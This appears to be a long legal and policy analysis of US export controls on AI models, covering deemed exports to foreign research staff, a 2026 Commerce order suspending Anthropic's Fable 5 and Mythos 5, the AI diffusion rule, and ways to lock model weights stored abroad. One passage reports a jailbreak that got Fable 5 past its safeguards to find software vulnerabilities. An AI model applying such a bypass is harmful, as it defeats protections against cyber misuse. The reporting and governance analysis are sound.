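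Visa data give a closer measure of non-citizen staff at individual companies. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, second only to Amazon. H-1B visas are temporary visas for skilled workers, so their holders are normally foreign persons. But the total covers all kinds of skilled jobs, not just AI research.

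Studies of top researchers usually record where people took their first degree. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of 675 authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted in 2019. Among those working at American institutions at the time, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in India and Europe. In the sample, 100 people had studied in China and worked in the United States. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, including 41 at companies.

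Neither the country of a researcher's first degree nor their birthplace is a good guide to legal status. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2010 may be an American citizen by now, and an American who studied in Toronto would count as Canadian. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found some years ago that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad. But CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reports that about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of the top American AI PhD programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. Because the law caps the number of green cards for each country of birth, people from India and China often wait many years, and a senior researcher with a decade in California can still be a foreign person.

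A large American developer therefore probably has many foreign persons on its research staff, but fewer than figures on birthplace or education suggest. Only its personnel records can show the actual number. At the London laboratory, 160 of the 200 research staff are foreign persons.

### Deemed exports and deemed re-exports

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which Commerce treats as an export to that person's country. If an American engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the employer may need the same licence as if it had sent the documents to Shanghai. A company works out whether it needs one in several steps:

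1. It checks that the export regulations cover the information. They exclude published material and the results of fundamental research.
2. It checks that the information is "technology" or source code, the human-readable instructions that a programmer writes. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version that a computer runs.
3. It asks whether there will be a release. Handing over code, showing someone a design or describing it in conversation can all count, if the other person learns the technology.
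4. It finds out whether the recipient is a foreign person.
5. It identifies the recipient's country, which is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A researcher who was born in Iran and later became Canadian counts as Canadian.
6. It looks up whether that technology needs a licence for that country. The answer is often no for Canada and yes for China.

The fourth step exempts permanent residents. A Chinese citizen with a green card can receive the technology in San Francisco as freely as an American can, but one on a work visa may need a licence for the same job.

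Outside the United States, the matching rule covers deemed re-exports, meaning releases of controlled American technology to a national of a third country. Sending source code from California to the London subsidiary is an export to the UK. The subsidiary normally needs no further permission to show the code to a British engineer, because the technology stays within the same company and country. Showing it to an Indian engineer there counts as a re-export to India, although the regulations exempt many releases to a company's regular employees, especially nationals of close allies.

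The 30 American citizens and 10 permanent residents in London are not foreign persons, so releasing technology to them there is not a deemed re-export. The parent may still need a licence to send the technology to London, because the licence requirement for an ordinary export depends on the destination and not on who receives it.

This use of nationality is unusual. The EU and the UK have no general equivalent, and their export controls mostly depend on where technology goes. A laboratory in Paris can usually share controlled technology with a foreign employee on the premises without an export licence. China's Export Control Law is closer to the American approach because it also covers releases to foreigners.

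### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports and re-exports and had no end date. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

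Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every "foreign national", including those Anthropic employs. This is slightly too broad, because a permanent resident from India is a foreign national but not a foreign person. The letter therefore did not prevent Anthropic from giving such an employee access in San Francisco.

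Anthropic could not separate foreign persons from other users that evening, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but most of the government's reasons came out later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber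 weapon work.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the department's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak existed but thought it trivial. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku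 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it used, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It had received only verbal evidence, and it argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, because no safeguard resists all jailbreaks. It still wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

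### The withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

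Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. By the time the models returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. The licence requirement included none of these promises, so the government gained more from negotiating over the order than from its terms.

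### The stated legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

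The second provision fits the danger better than it fits an order this broad. A model that helps people break into computers would plainly interest a Chinese or Russian intelligence service. But the order also covered a Canadian lawyer in Toronto and a Danish nurse in Chicago, and Commerce did not explain in its letter how their access created that risk. Commerce normally sends is-informed letters about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cites letters to American chip companies about Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programmes.

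The government could reply that it can't tell in advance which foreign users work for an intelligence service or would pass their access on to one. That is a reasonable argument for a broad order in an emergency, but it weakens the longer the order lasts, since officials have time to write a narrower one.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need the process used for licences. His answer explains why Commerce skipped the review it gives to licence applications, but not why it could skip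 the separate process for emerging technologies.

### Whether using a model is an export

Even if Commerce can control an AI model, it can require an export licence only for an export or a transfer. Anthropic's customers send questions to a server over the internet and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

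Commerce's earlier statements support this view. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting customers use software on a remote server is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and all three were still on Commerce's website in June 2026.

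The House has also acted as if Commerce lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have little purpose if Commerce could already do so, although courts are often reluctant to draw conclusions from bills that have not become law.

Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers transfer much of what makes a model valuable, the government can argue that they release the technology a little at a time. *Harvard Law Review* responds that giving object code to a foreign person is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source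 code. The comparison is a good one for an ordinary customer with a few hundred questions, but less convincing for an organisation that sends millions in order to build a copy.

Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat individual answers as technology. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled cyber tool might qualify. This theory could justify banning particular kinds of answers, but it does not easily justify the order Lutnick sent, which named the models and mentioned no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

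An order against foreign research staff who can open the weights or the source code has a stronger legal basis than one against foreign customers. Rozenshtein calls the weights the clearest fit for export control, and *Harvard Law Review* agrees that access to them is probably a release. But a researcher who only types requests into an internal version of the model is legally much like a customer, and more of a laboratory's staff will work this way as models take over more of the coding and experiments.

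### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, and its product depended on Fable 5. On 23 June the company sued in the federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary ban on enforcement.

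Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which are exempt from IEEPA. The second argument was weaker because Commerce had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption.

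Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether remote use of a model is an export. Commerce can try the same approach again, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The next developer to receive such a letter would have good arguments against it, but would have to decide whether to risk criminal penalties while a court considered those arguments.

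### How a nationality rule became a general shutdown

Anthropic disabled the models for Americans, though Lutnick had not ordered it to, because it had, in its own words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Users usually provide an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. The company could have blocked connections from other countries, but that would have left a French student in Boston with access and cut off an American on holiday in France.

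To comply without shutting off access for everyone, a developer would have to collect passports or residence documents from its users beforehand. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, such checks would be expensive and would drive some customers away, and the collected documents would be a very attractive target for identity thieves. The checks would be much more practical for a restricted model like Mythos 5, which had a short list of partners.

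Employers know more about their staff. American companies must check every new employee's right to work, and when they sponsor someone for the most common skilled-worker visas, they must also certify whether the job needs an export licence. A developer could probably list its foreign staff within a day. The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees as a group, which assumes the company could identify them.

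A general shutdown might suit a government that wants to stop the public from using a dangerous model, but it is much less useful for stopping research. Under the June order, American citizens and permanent residents in San Francisco could legally have gone on studying the same model and building its successor, since nobody was exporting anything. If the danger comes from the research, the government needs an order that binds everyone at the site, and its territorial jurisdiction already supports such an order within the United States.

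The order worked so quickly because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist, as they do for chips with serial numbers. The June case suggests that a single company can also be a chokepoint for software, as long as users have to go through it to reach the model. Commerce didn't have to find or threaten any of the foreign users. Enforcement would have been much harder if a foreign company had already held a copy of the weights and refused to cooperate.

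### Applying the June order to the 160 staff in London

Suppose that on the first day of the 90-day halt, Commerce sends the hypothetical developer a letter worded like Anthropic's. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so Commerce would also need to send one to the UK subsidiary. The table shows how the ordinary rules and the letter would treat different people, assuming the technology needs a licence for China and India but not for the UK.

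| Person | Ordinary rules | Letter worded like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco | Needs a licence (deemed export to China) | Needs a licence |
| Chinese citizen with a green card in San Francisco | Needs no licence | Needs no licence |
| British citizen in London | Needs no licence | Needs a licence |
| Indian citizen in London | Needs a licence (deemed re-export to India), unless an exception for regular staff applies | Needs a licence |
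| US citizen in London | Needs no licence | Parent needs a licence to send the technology to London |

The letter would be most effective at stopping new help from the United States. The parent could not send the 160 staff new weights or source code, and its engineers could not explain controlled technology to them on a video call. If the London staff normally use the model through the parent's servers in Virginia, the parent would also have to cut off that access or rely on the untested argument that remote use is not an export, a risk few companies would take in an emergency.

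The method starts to fail with the subsidiary's own copy in Norway. Many of the 160 have already seen the weights and the training code, and Commerce cannot undo a release that was lawful at the time. Engineers also don't need a licence to remember how the code works. The government would have to argue that each new session with the model is another release, the same disputed theory it used for Anthropic's customers. Its case would be stronger for a new recruit who had never had access.

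If the subsidiary defied the letter, Commerce could fine it or cut off its supply of American technology. Its 160 employees would face less personal risk than their American colleagues, because they have no US passport to lose and some have no other tie to the United States.

Nationality rules can also hinder a safe halt. Rozenshtein warned in June that Commerce might be barring the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and the order did cover Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks before Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5. The person in London who knows how to lock the Norwegian servers may be Norwegian. Any general licence for safe shutdown work should cover staff of every nationality.

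Commerce would also be unwise to exempt the British staff and stop only those from, say, China. The subsidiary would then have to treat its employees differently because of their nationality, which British equality law generally forbids, and an American order would not be a defence. Suspending the whole team's work on full pay would avoid most of that problem.

### Visas, contracts and secondary sanctions

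The government also has weaker tools it can use against foreign researchers themselves. Immigration law gives it the most discretion. The President can suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States", and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court read that power broadly. The government could announce that it would refuse a visa to anyone who kept working on the model during a halt. Like the threat of an American criminal charge, this would worry only researchers who hoped to live in or visit the United States.

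Visa pressure can drive away researchers who are deciding where to build their careers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays for Chinese applicants since 2018 and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Even so, only ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left for China, which is good evidence that established researchers tolerate a lot of difficulty before they move. But this evidence covers the years before the June order, so it doesn't measure how researchers would react to losing access to their employer's models.

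A few departures can also matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. His company's Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about researchers who never come to the United States. Their figures for a later conference, in 2022, suggest that a growing share of China's best AI researchers were staying home, although they note that the data are limited.

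Contracts can reach the 160 more directly than visas can. The parent could require each new employee of the group to agree to stop work on a model when the parent announces a halt, and to lose any unvested shares in the parent if they refuse. The government could encourage this by making such clauses a condition of the export licence for London. The clause would bind employees of any nationality, but it would have to be reasonable. It could not stop anyone from resigning, and a developer with unusually strict terms would have to pay more or lose candidates to competitors.

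Secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for conduct that has no other connection with the United States, are the harshest option. Under IEEPA, the Treasury could freeze a foreign researcher's American property and forbid Americans to do business with them, if the President had declared a suitable emergency. The effects extend well beyond the researcher's work. After the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025, one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal.

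Sanctions against the London staff would punish them for lawful work in an allied country. Sanctions would also stop the American parent from paying them to stay at home, unless the Treasury licensed the payments. The threat might persuade a few key researchers to stop, but Britain would almost certainly object, and foreign scientists elsewhere would have a new reason to avoid American employers.

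Rozenshtein expects that lasting controls on foreign staff would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the people they need. Losing those people is a security problem as well as an economic one for a government trying to control dangerous research. A researcher who leaves London for a laboratory in Paris or Beijing takes their knowledge with them. If the new employer has no American owner and uses no American technology, US export controls no longer apply to the researcher's work.

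## Model weights stored in other countries

Someone who leaves a laboratory with a copy of the weights takes the model itself, rather than only what they remember. The hypothetical halt order covers the parent's copy in Virginia, the UK subsidiary's in Norway and the joint venture's in Singapore. To have these copies locked, the US government has to know whom to order, which depends only partly on the country where each copy is stored.

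### Four separate facts about a copy

People who call a set of weights "American" may mean that the copy is in the United States, that an American company owns it, that an American can delete or move it, or that American engineers trained the model. Each of these facts gives a state a different kind of claim. Four states can have claims to the same copy if, for example, American engineers trained the model, a UK subsidiary owns the rights to the weights and keeps them in Norway, and the administrator on duty is a German working in Berlin.

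| Fact about the Norwegian copy | State with a claim | What that state can do |
|---|---|---|
| The servers are in Norway | Norway | Send police to seize or disconnect them |
| A British company owns the rights | United Kingdom | Order the company to stop using the weights |
| The person who can delete or move the files is in Berlin | Germany | Order that person to lock the files, and punish a refusal |
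| The technology is American | United States | Require a licence before anyone sends the weights to a new country or holder |

The American claim in the table covers transfers but not continued use, so the United States would do better to find a person or company under its jurisdiction that already controls the copy.

### Orders to a holder at home

American courts can tell a party under their jurisdiction what to do with property in another country. In *United States v. First National City Bank* (1965), the tax authorities believed a Uruguayan company called Omar owed about $19 million in US taxes. Omar had money at the Montevideo branch of a New York bank. A federal court ordered the bank not to pay out or move the money while the case continued, although the court did not yet have jurisdiction over Omar.

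The Supreme Court upheld the order. The New York court had jurisdiction over the bank, which had "actual, practical control" over its branches, so the court could make the bank freeze property held at them. The justices had seen no evidence that the freeze would break Uruguayan law, and the lower court could change its order if it turned out to.

On the same reasoning, a court could order the Delaware parent to lock any weights it controls abroad. But the Montevideo branch was part of the bank, whereas the UK subsidiary is a separate company. A bank can also freeze a deposit, which is a debt it owes its customer, by not paying. A model, however, keeps running until someone stops it, and locking one copy has no effect on the others. Finally, a tax statute allowed the court in the bank case to issue such orders, and a halt on research would need its own statute.

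The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies a similar idea to data. In 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft refused because the emails were on a server in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the statute behind the warrant did not extend to data stored abroad. The government appealed, but Congress amended the statute through the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court decided, and the Court dismissed the case. Providers must now preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

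The Act is a weaker precedent for weights than it looks. It applies to companies that provide communications or computing services, and to their customers' data. If the UK subsidiary rents its Norwegian servers from an American cloud company, investigators with a warrant might be able to obtain a copy of the weights. The laboratory could still use its own copy, because the Act covers disclosure and gives no power to stop a customer's work. An order to preserve the data would even require the cloud company to keep weights that officials seeking a halt might want deleted.

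It is also unclear how far a parent has "control" of what its subsidiary stores. The CLOUD Act doesn't define the term, but American courts have interpreted it in the rules on evidence for civil lawsuits. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document on demand, and others ask whether it can obtain the document in practice. A parent that owns all the shares and regularly exchanges files with its subsidiary will often meet either test. A 40 per cent shareholder usually won't, unless a contract gives it access.

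English courts have been stricter. In *Lonrho v Shell* (1980), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Shell and BP had no power over documents belonging to their subsidiaries in southern Africa. The local boards had refused to release the documents, and the rules of evidence did not require a parent to rewrite a subsidiary's constitution to get them.

Even the broad American test for control would not be enough for a halt. A company can satisfy a request for evidence by producing one copy of the weights, but a halt requires it to lock every copy. Congress could define control as the ability to lock, delete or cut off a copy, including the right to instruct someone else to do so. A parent company that held the administrator's password in Virginia would then have to use it to carry out the halt, whichever company in the group owned the weights.

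### Ownership within a corporate group

Ownership of the weights is less certain than ownership of the servers. The Norwegian company that rents out the machines owns the disks but has no right to use the information on them. Copyright may not protect the weights, because American law requires a human author and a computer sets them automatically during training. Developers rely mainly on contracts and on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information only while its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret.

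Corporate groups often give such rights to a foreign subsidiary for tax reasons. In 2010 Facebook gave an Irish subsidiary the rights to use its technology outside the United States and Canada. The hypothetical parent could similarly assign the rights in its model to the UK subsidiary without moving any files.

That would both limit and expand the government's options. The parent could no longer stop the London subsidiary by suspending its licence, and would have to rely on its votes as a shareholder. But British ownership would make it easier to use IEEPA against the copy in Virginia, because it would supply the foreign interest the Act requires. Federal agents could also still seize the Virginia servers with a court order, since the servers would remain on American soil.

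In the Singapore venture, the parent probably owns the original weights, and the venture may own the improvements it makes. If the venture has retrained the model on its own data, the partner could argue that it need not give up the new version when the licence ends. The contract should settle this before delivery, preferably by applying the same halt to the new version as to the original.

### The 2025 control on weights

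The Commerce Department tried to regulate weights directly in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its Bureau of Industry and Security explained why in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The basic designs of AI models are often public or fairly easy to work out, so the weights are the part most worth stealing. The bureau thought that any export of an advanced model, even to a trusted company in an allied country, increased the risk of theft or diversion. But it accepted that American developers may need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it aimed to allow foreign storage under strict security.

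The 2025 rule added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Department's control list. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Anyone who wanted to send covered weights to another country, or to a new holder in the same country, needed a licence or an exception. The FRONTIER Act's July text later used nearly the same computing threshold to define a frontier developer.

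Published weights were exempt, and so were some closed models above the threshold. Under the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, instead describes the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Such a model could still be controlled if its developer had used computing power inefficiently to train it.

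This moving threshold makes sense because there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download an equally good one. It also gives foreign developers some influence over the American control. If a Chinese company published a model that took an enormous amount of computing to match, the threshold would rise and some American closed models would no longer need a licence.

The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States, through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to foreign products made with American technology. In this case the product was the set of weights, and the data centre counted as the plant that produced it. *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the rule covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. Nearly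 all the chips that leading developers use fit that description. The control still applied after someone fine-tuned a foreign model (trained it further for a particular task) or compressed it.

Foreign companies could also come under the rule by training models in the United States. Commerce warned American cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to take the finished weights abroad. Customers that did would need a licence, even though no American had designed the model.

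### Origin compared with nationality

Whether the diffusion rule applied depended mainly on what someone was sending and which chips had produced it. Its results were therefore very different from those of a law based on the nationality of whoever is acting.

| Situation, assuming an advanced closed model unless stated | Could the United States regulate it on the basis of nationality? | Did the diffusion rule cover it? |
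|---|---|---|
| A French company trains a model in Paris on American chips and sends the weights to Brazil | No | Yes, and Commerce would normally refuse a licence for a Brazilian company |
| A US citizen trains a model in China on chips with no American technology | Yes | No |
| An American developer publishes its weights for anyone to download | Yes, within the limits of the First Amendment | No |
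| The American parent sends weights to its UK subsidiary's servers in Norway | Yes | Yes, but without a licence if storage is secure enough |
| The American parent sends weights to the Singapore venture | Yes | Yes, and Commerce would normally refuse a licence |

The last two rows show that a company's nationality still mattered under the rule, because the exceptions depended on it. AGORA's copy lists the United States and 18 close partners, including Norway and the UK but not Singapore. A company could receive weights without a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of these countries and it kept the weights in a secure facility. It could even store them in Singapore, but not in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. For companies with parents headquartered elsewhere, Commerce would presume that it should refuse a licence.

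The Singapore venture's difficulty therefore came more from its ownership than its location. If the American company had bought out the local partner, the same servers in the same building could have held the weights without a licence, provided they met the security conditions.

### What happened to the rule

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements applied, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce sent a new rule, intended to repeal parts of the old one, for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

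The old rule remained in the federal regulations during this time, and the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) found that it was still legally in effect. The office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, since the government normally has five years to bring an export-control case. When Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models that June, he relied on other provisions, although 4E091 was still formally available.

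Commerce repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that the new regulations remove 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that Commerce also deleted the direct product rule for weights and the definition of "model weights". The new regulations are an interim rule open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so Commerce may still revise them.

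The American government has therefore lost its standing licence requirement for advanced weights and its express claim over weights that foreigners train abroad. It still has some power over unpublished American weights, which count as American technology even though the control list has no entry for them. Commerce can require a licence to export them by sending an is-informed letter, as Lutnick did, or by applying its rules on military and intelligence users.

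The November rule also contains an idea Commerce could adapt for weights already abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, its controls on advanced chips can apply when the owner of a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, for instance by starting to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The export regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. If Commerce imposed a similar control on weights, it could argue that the London laboratory needed a licence to start using the Norwegian copy to train a successor model after using it only to answer customers' questions. The argument would not work against continuing research that was already under way.

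### How easily weights spread

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it to another country in about 27 minutes. Copying the model costs almost nothing, although training it may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An order that reaches the developer a day late may therefore not cover a copy made in the meantime.

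The security conditions in the diffusion rule were meant to make copying slower and easier to notice. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a two-terabyte file, this covered any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second, a speed below that of ordinary home internet. Physical requirements included a ban on windows in server rooms and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Conditions like these would help a halt far more than a ban on transfers alone, because they leave records of where the weights have gone.

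Once weights are public, no government can get them back. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had downloaded the model could share it again. A halt order could forbid a developer's own staff to work on a published model, but it could not stop others from running it. A government worried about a particular model therefore has to act before its release.

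### Proving that a copy is gone

An inspector can check that a particular disk no longer contains the weights, but cannot prove that there are no copies elsewhere. Engineers make backups, save intermediate versions during training, and produce smaller versions that run on cheaper machines. Ordinary deletion is also unreliable because a computer often marks the space as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it.

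Regulators have so far relied largely on developers' word. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent, and to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. This approach is reasonable when a company has little to gain from keeping an old model, but it is much less reassuring for a frontier model worth billions of dollars, which one dissatisfied engineer could hide on a drive at home.

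A 90-day halt should require developers to lock model weights instead of deleting them. Locking lets a developer resume work afterwards, so it has less reason to hide a copy, and it preserves evidence of what the laboratory was doing. Locking is also easier to verify if the developer has encrypted the weights beforehand.

### Keys held at home

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the right key can read them. If the UK subsidiary keeps encrypted weights in Norway and the parent keeps the key in Virginia, the subsidiary cannot load the model unless the parent releases the key. The parent can lock the Norwegian copy without visiting Norway or getting anyone there to help. This makes the weights much more like the deposit in Montevideo, because the parent can freeze them by refusing to do something at home. Destroying every copy of the key would effectively delete all copies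 of the weights encrypted with it, including backups the parent had forgotten.

But the key controls only encrypted copies, and a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Withholding the key therefore doesn't stop a model that is already loaded, though a developer can make each server request permission from Virginia every hour and shut down if it gets none. It is harder to stop an administrator in Norway, who may be able to save a decrypted copy while the servers there are running. Some recent AI chips can protect data in memory and prove to the key's owner that they are running approved software, but researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of these protections.

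Laboratories will also resist depending on one office for permission, because a network fault in Virginia could stop all work in London. A developer can reduce this risk by mathematically dividing the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to recover it, and keeping one part in London and the other two in separate American offices. London would then need the agreement of only one American office, and could turn to either if the other failed. If London held two parts, it could recover the key alone, and the American offices could not halt its work by withholding permission.

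US export regulations generally do not treat storing unclassified technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption as an export, unless the company deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the key can require the same licence as handing over the technology. If a company stores an encrypted file in Norway and someone in Virginia sends the key to London months later, the important event for the Commerce Department may therefore be the sending of the key.

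### Locking the copies in Virginia, Norway and Singapore

The Virginia copy is the easiest to lock. With a suitable statute, the government could order the parent and the data centre's operator to shut down the model, encrypt every copy in the building and give the keys to an independent custodian. Inspectors could check the files against the developer's inventory using hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if even one weight changes. They could also read the access logs and monitor electricity use, because a large training run uses too much power to hide easily. The main uncertainty would be whether any copies were missing from the inventory. The government could require the developer to search for them, make the responsible managers swear to the result, and protect employees who report a hidden copy.

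In Norway the result depends on who has the keys and passwords. If the parent has them, a US court can order it to lock the copy, which may take minutes. The parent should first get written authority from the subsidiary, because interfering with another company's computers can be a crime in both Britain and Norway. A wholly owned subsidiary can grant this authority in advance in its contract for the weights. Good evidence of compliance would include key server records showing that requests from London were refused, a statement from the server owner that the machines are idle, and logs of any large transfers in the weeks before the order.

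If only the London subsidiary has the keys, the United States has to rely on the parent's votes and the American staff. If that fails, it could turn to the owner of the servers. A Norwegian company with no American parent does not have to obey a US order, although it may agree to disconnect a customer that has broken its contract. If the servers belong to the Norwegian arm of an American cloud company, the government could order the American company to have the account suspended. That would stop the model on those servers, but not on any others the subsidiary had already copied it to. Norway's own authorities could seize the machines if Norwegian law gave them grounds, and only they could force the data centre to admit American inspectors.

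The Singapore copy is the hardest to lock. The United States can order the parent to stop sending updates, suspend the venture's licence if the contract allows it, and refuse to renew any key it still controls. The Commerce Department could also require the venture to get a licence from the department before passing the weights on. But neither order would make the local partner switch off an unencrypted copy the venture lawfully received. The parent could sue in Singapore or go to arbitration for breach of its licence to the venture. An urgent court order might stop the venture's work within the 90 days if the contract clearly required a pause.

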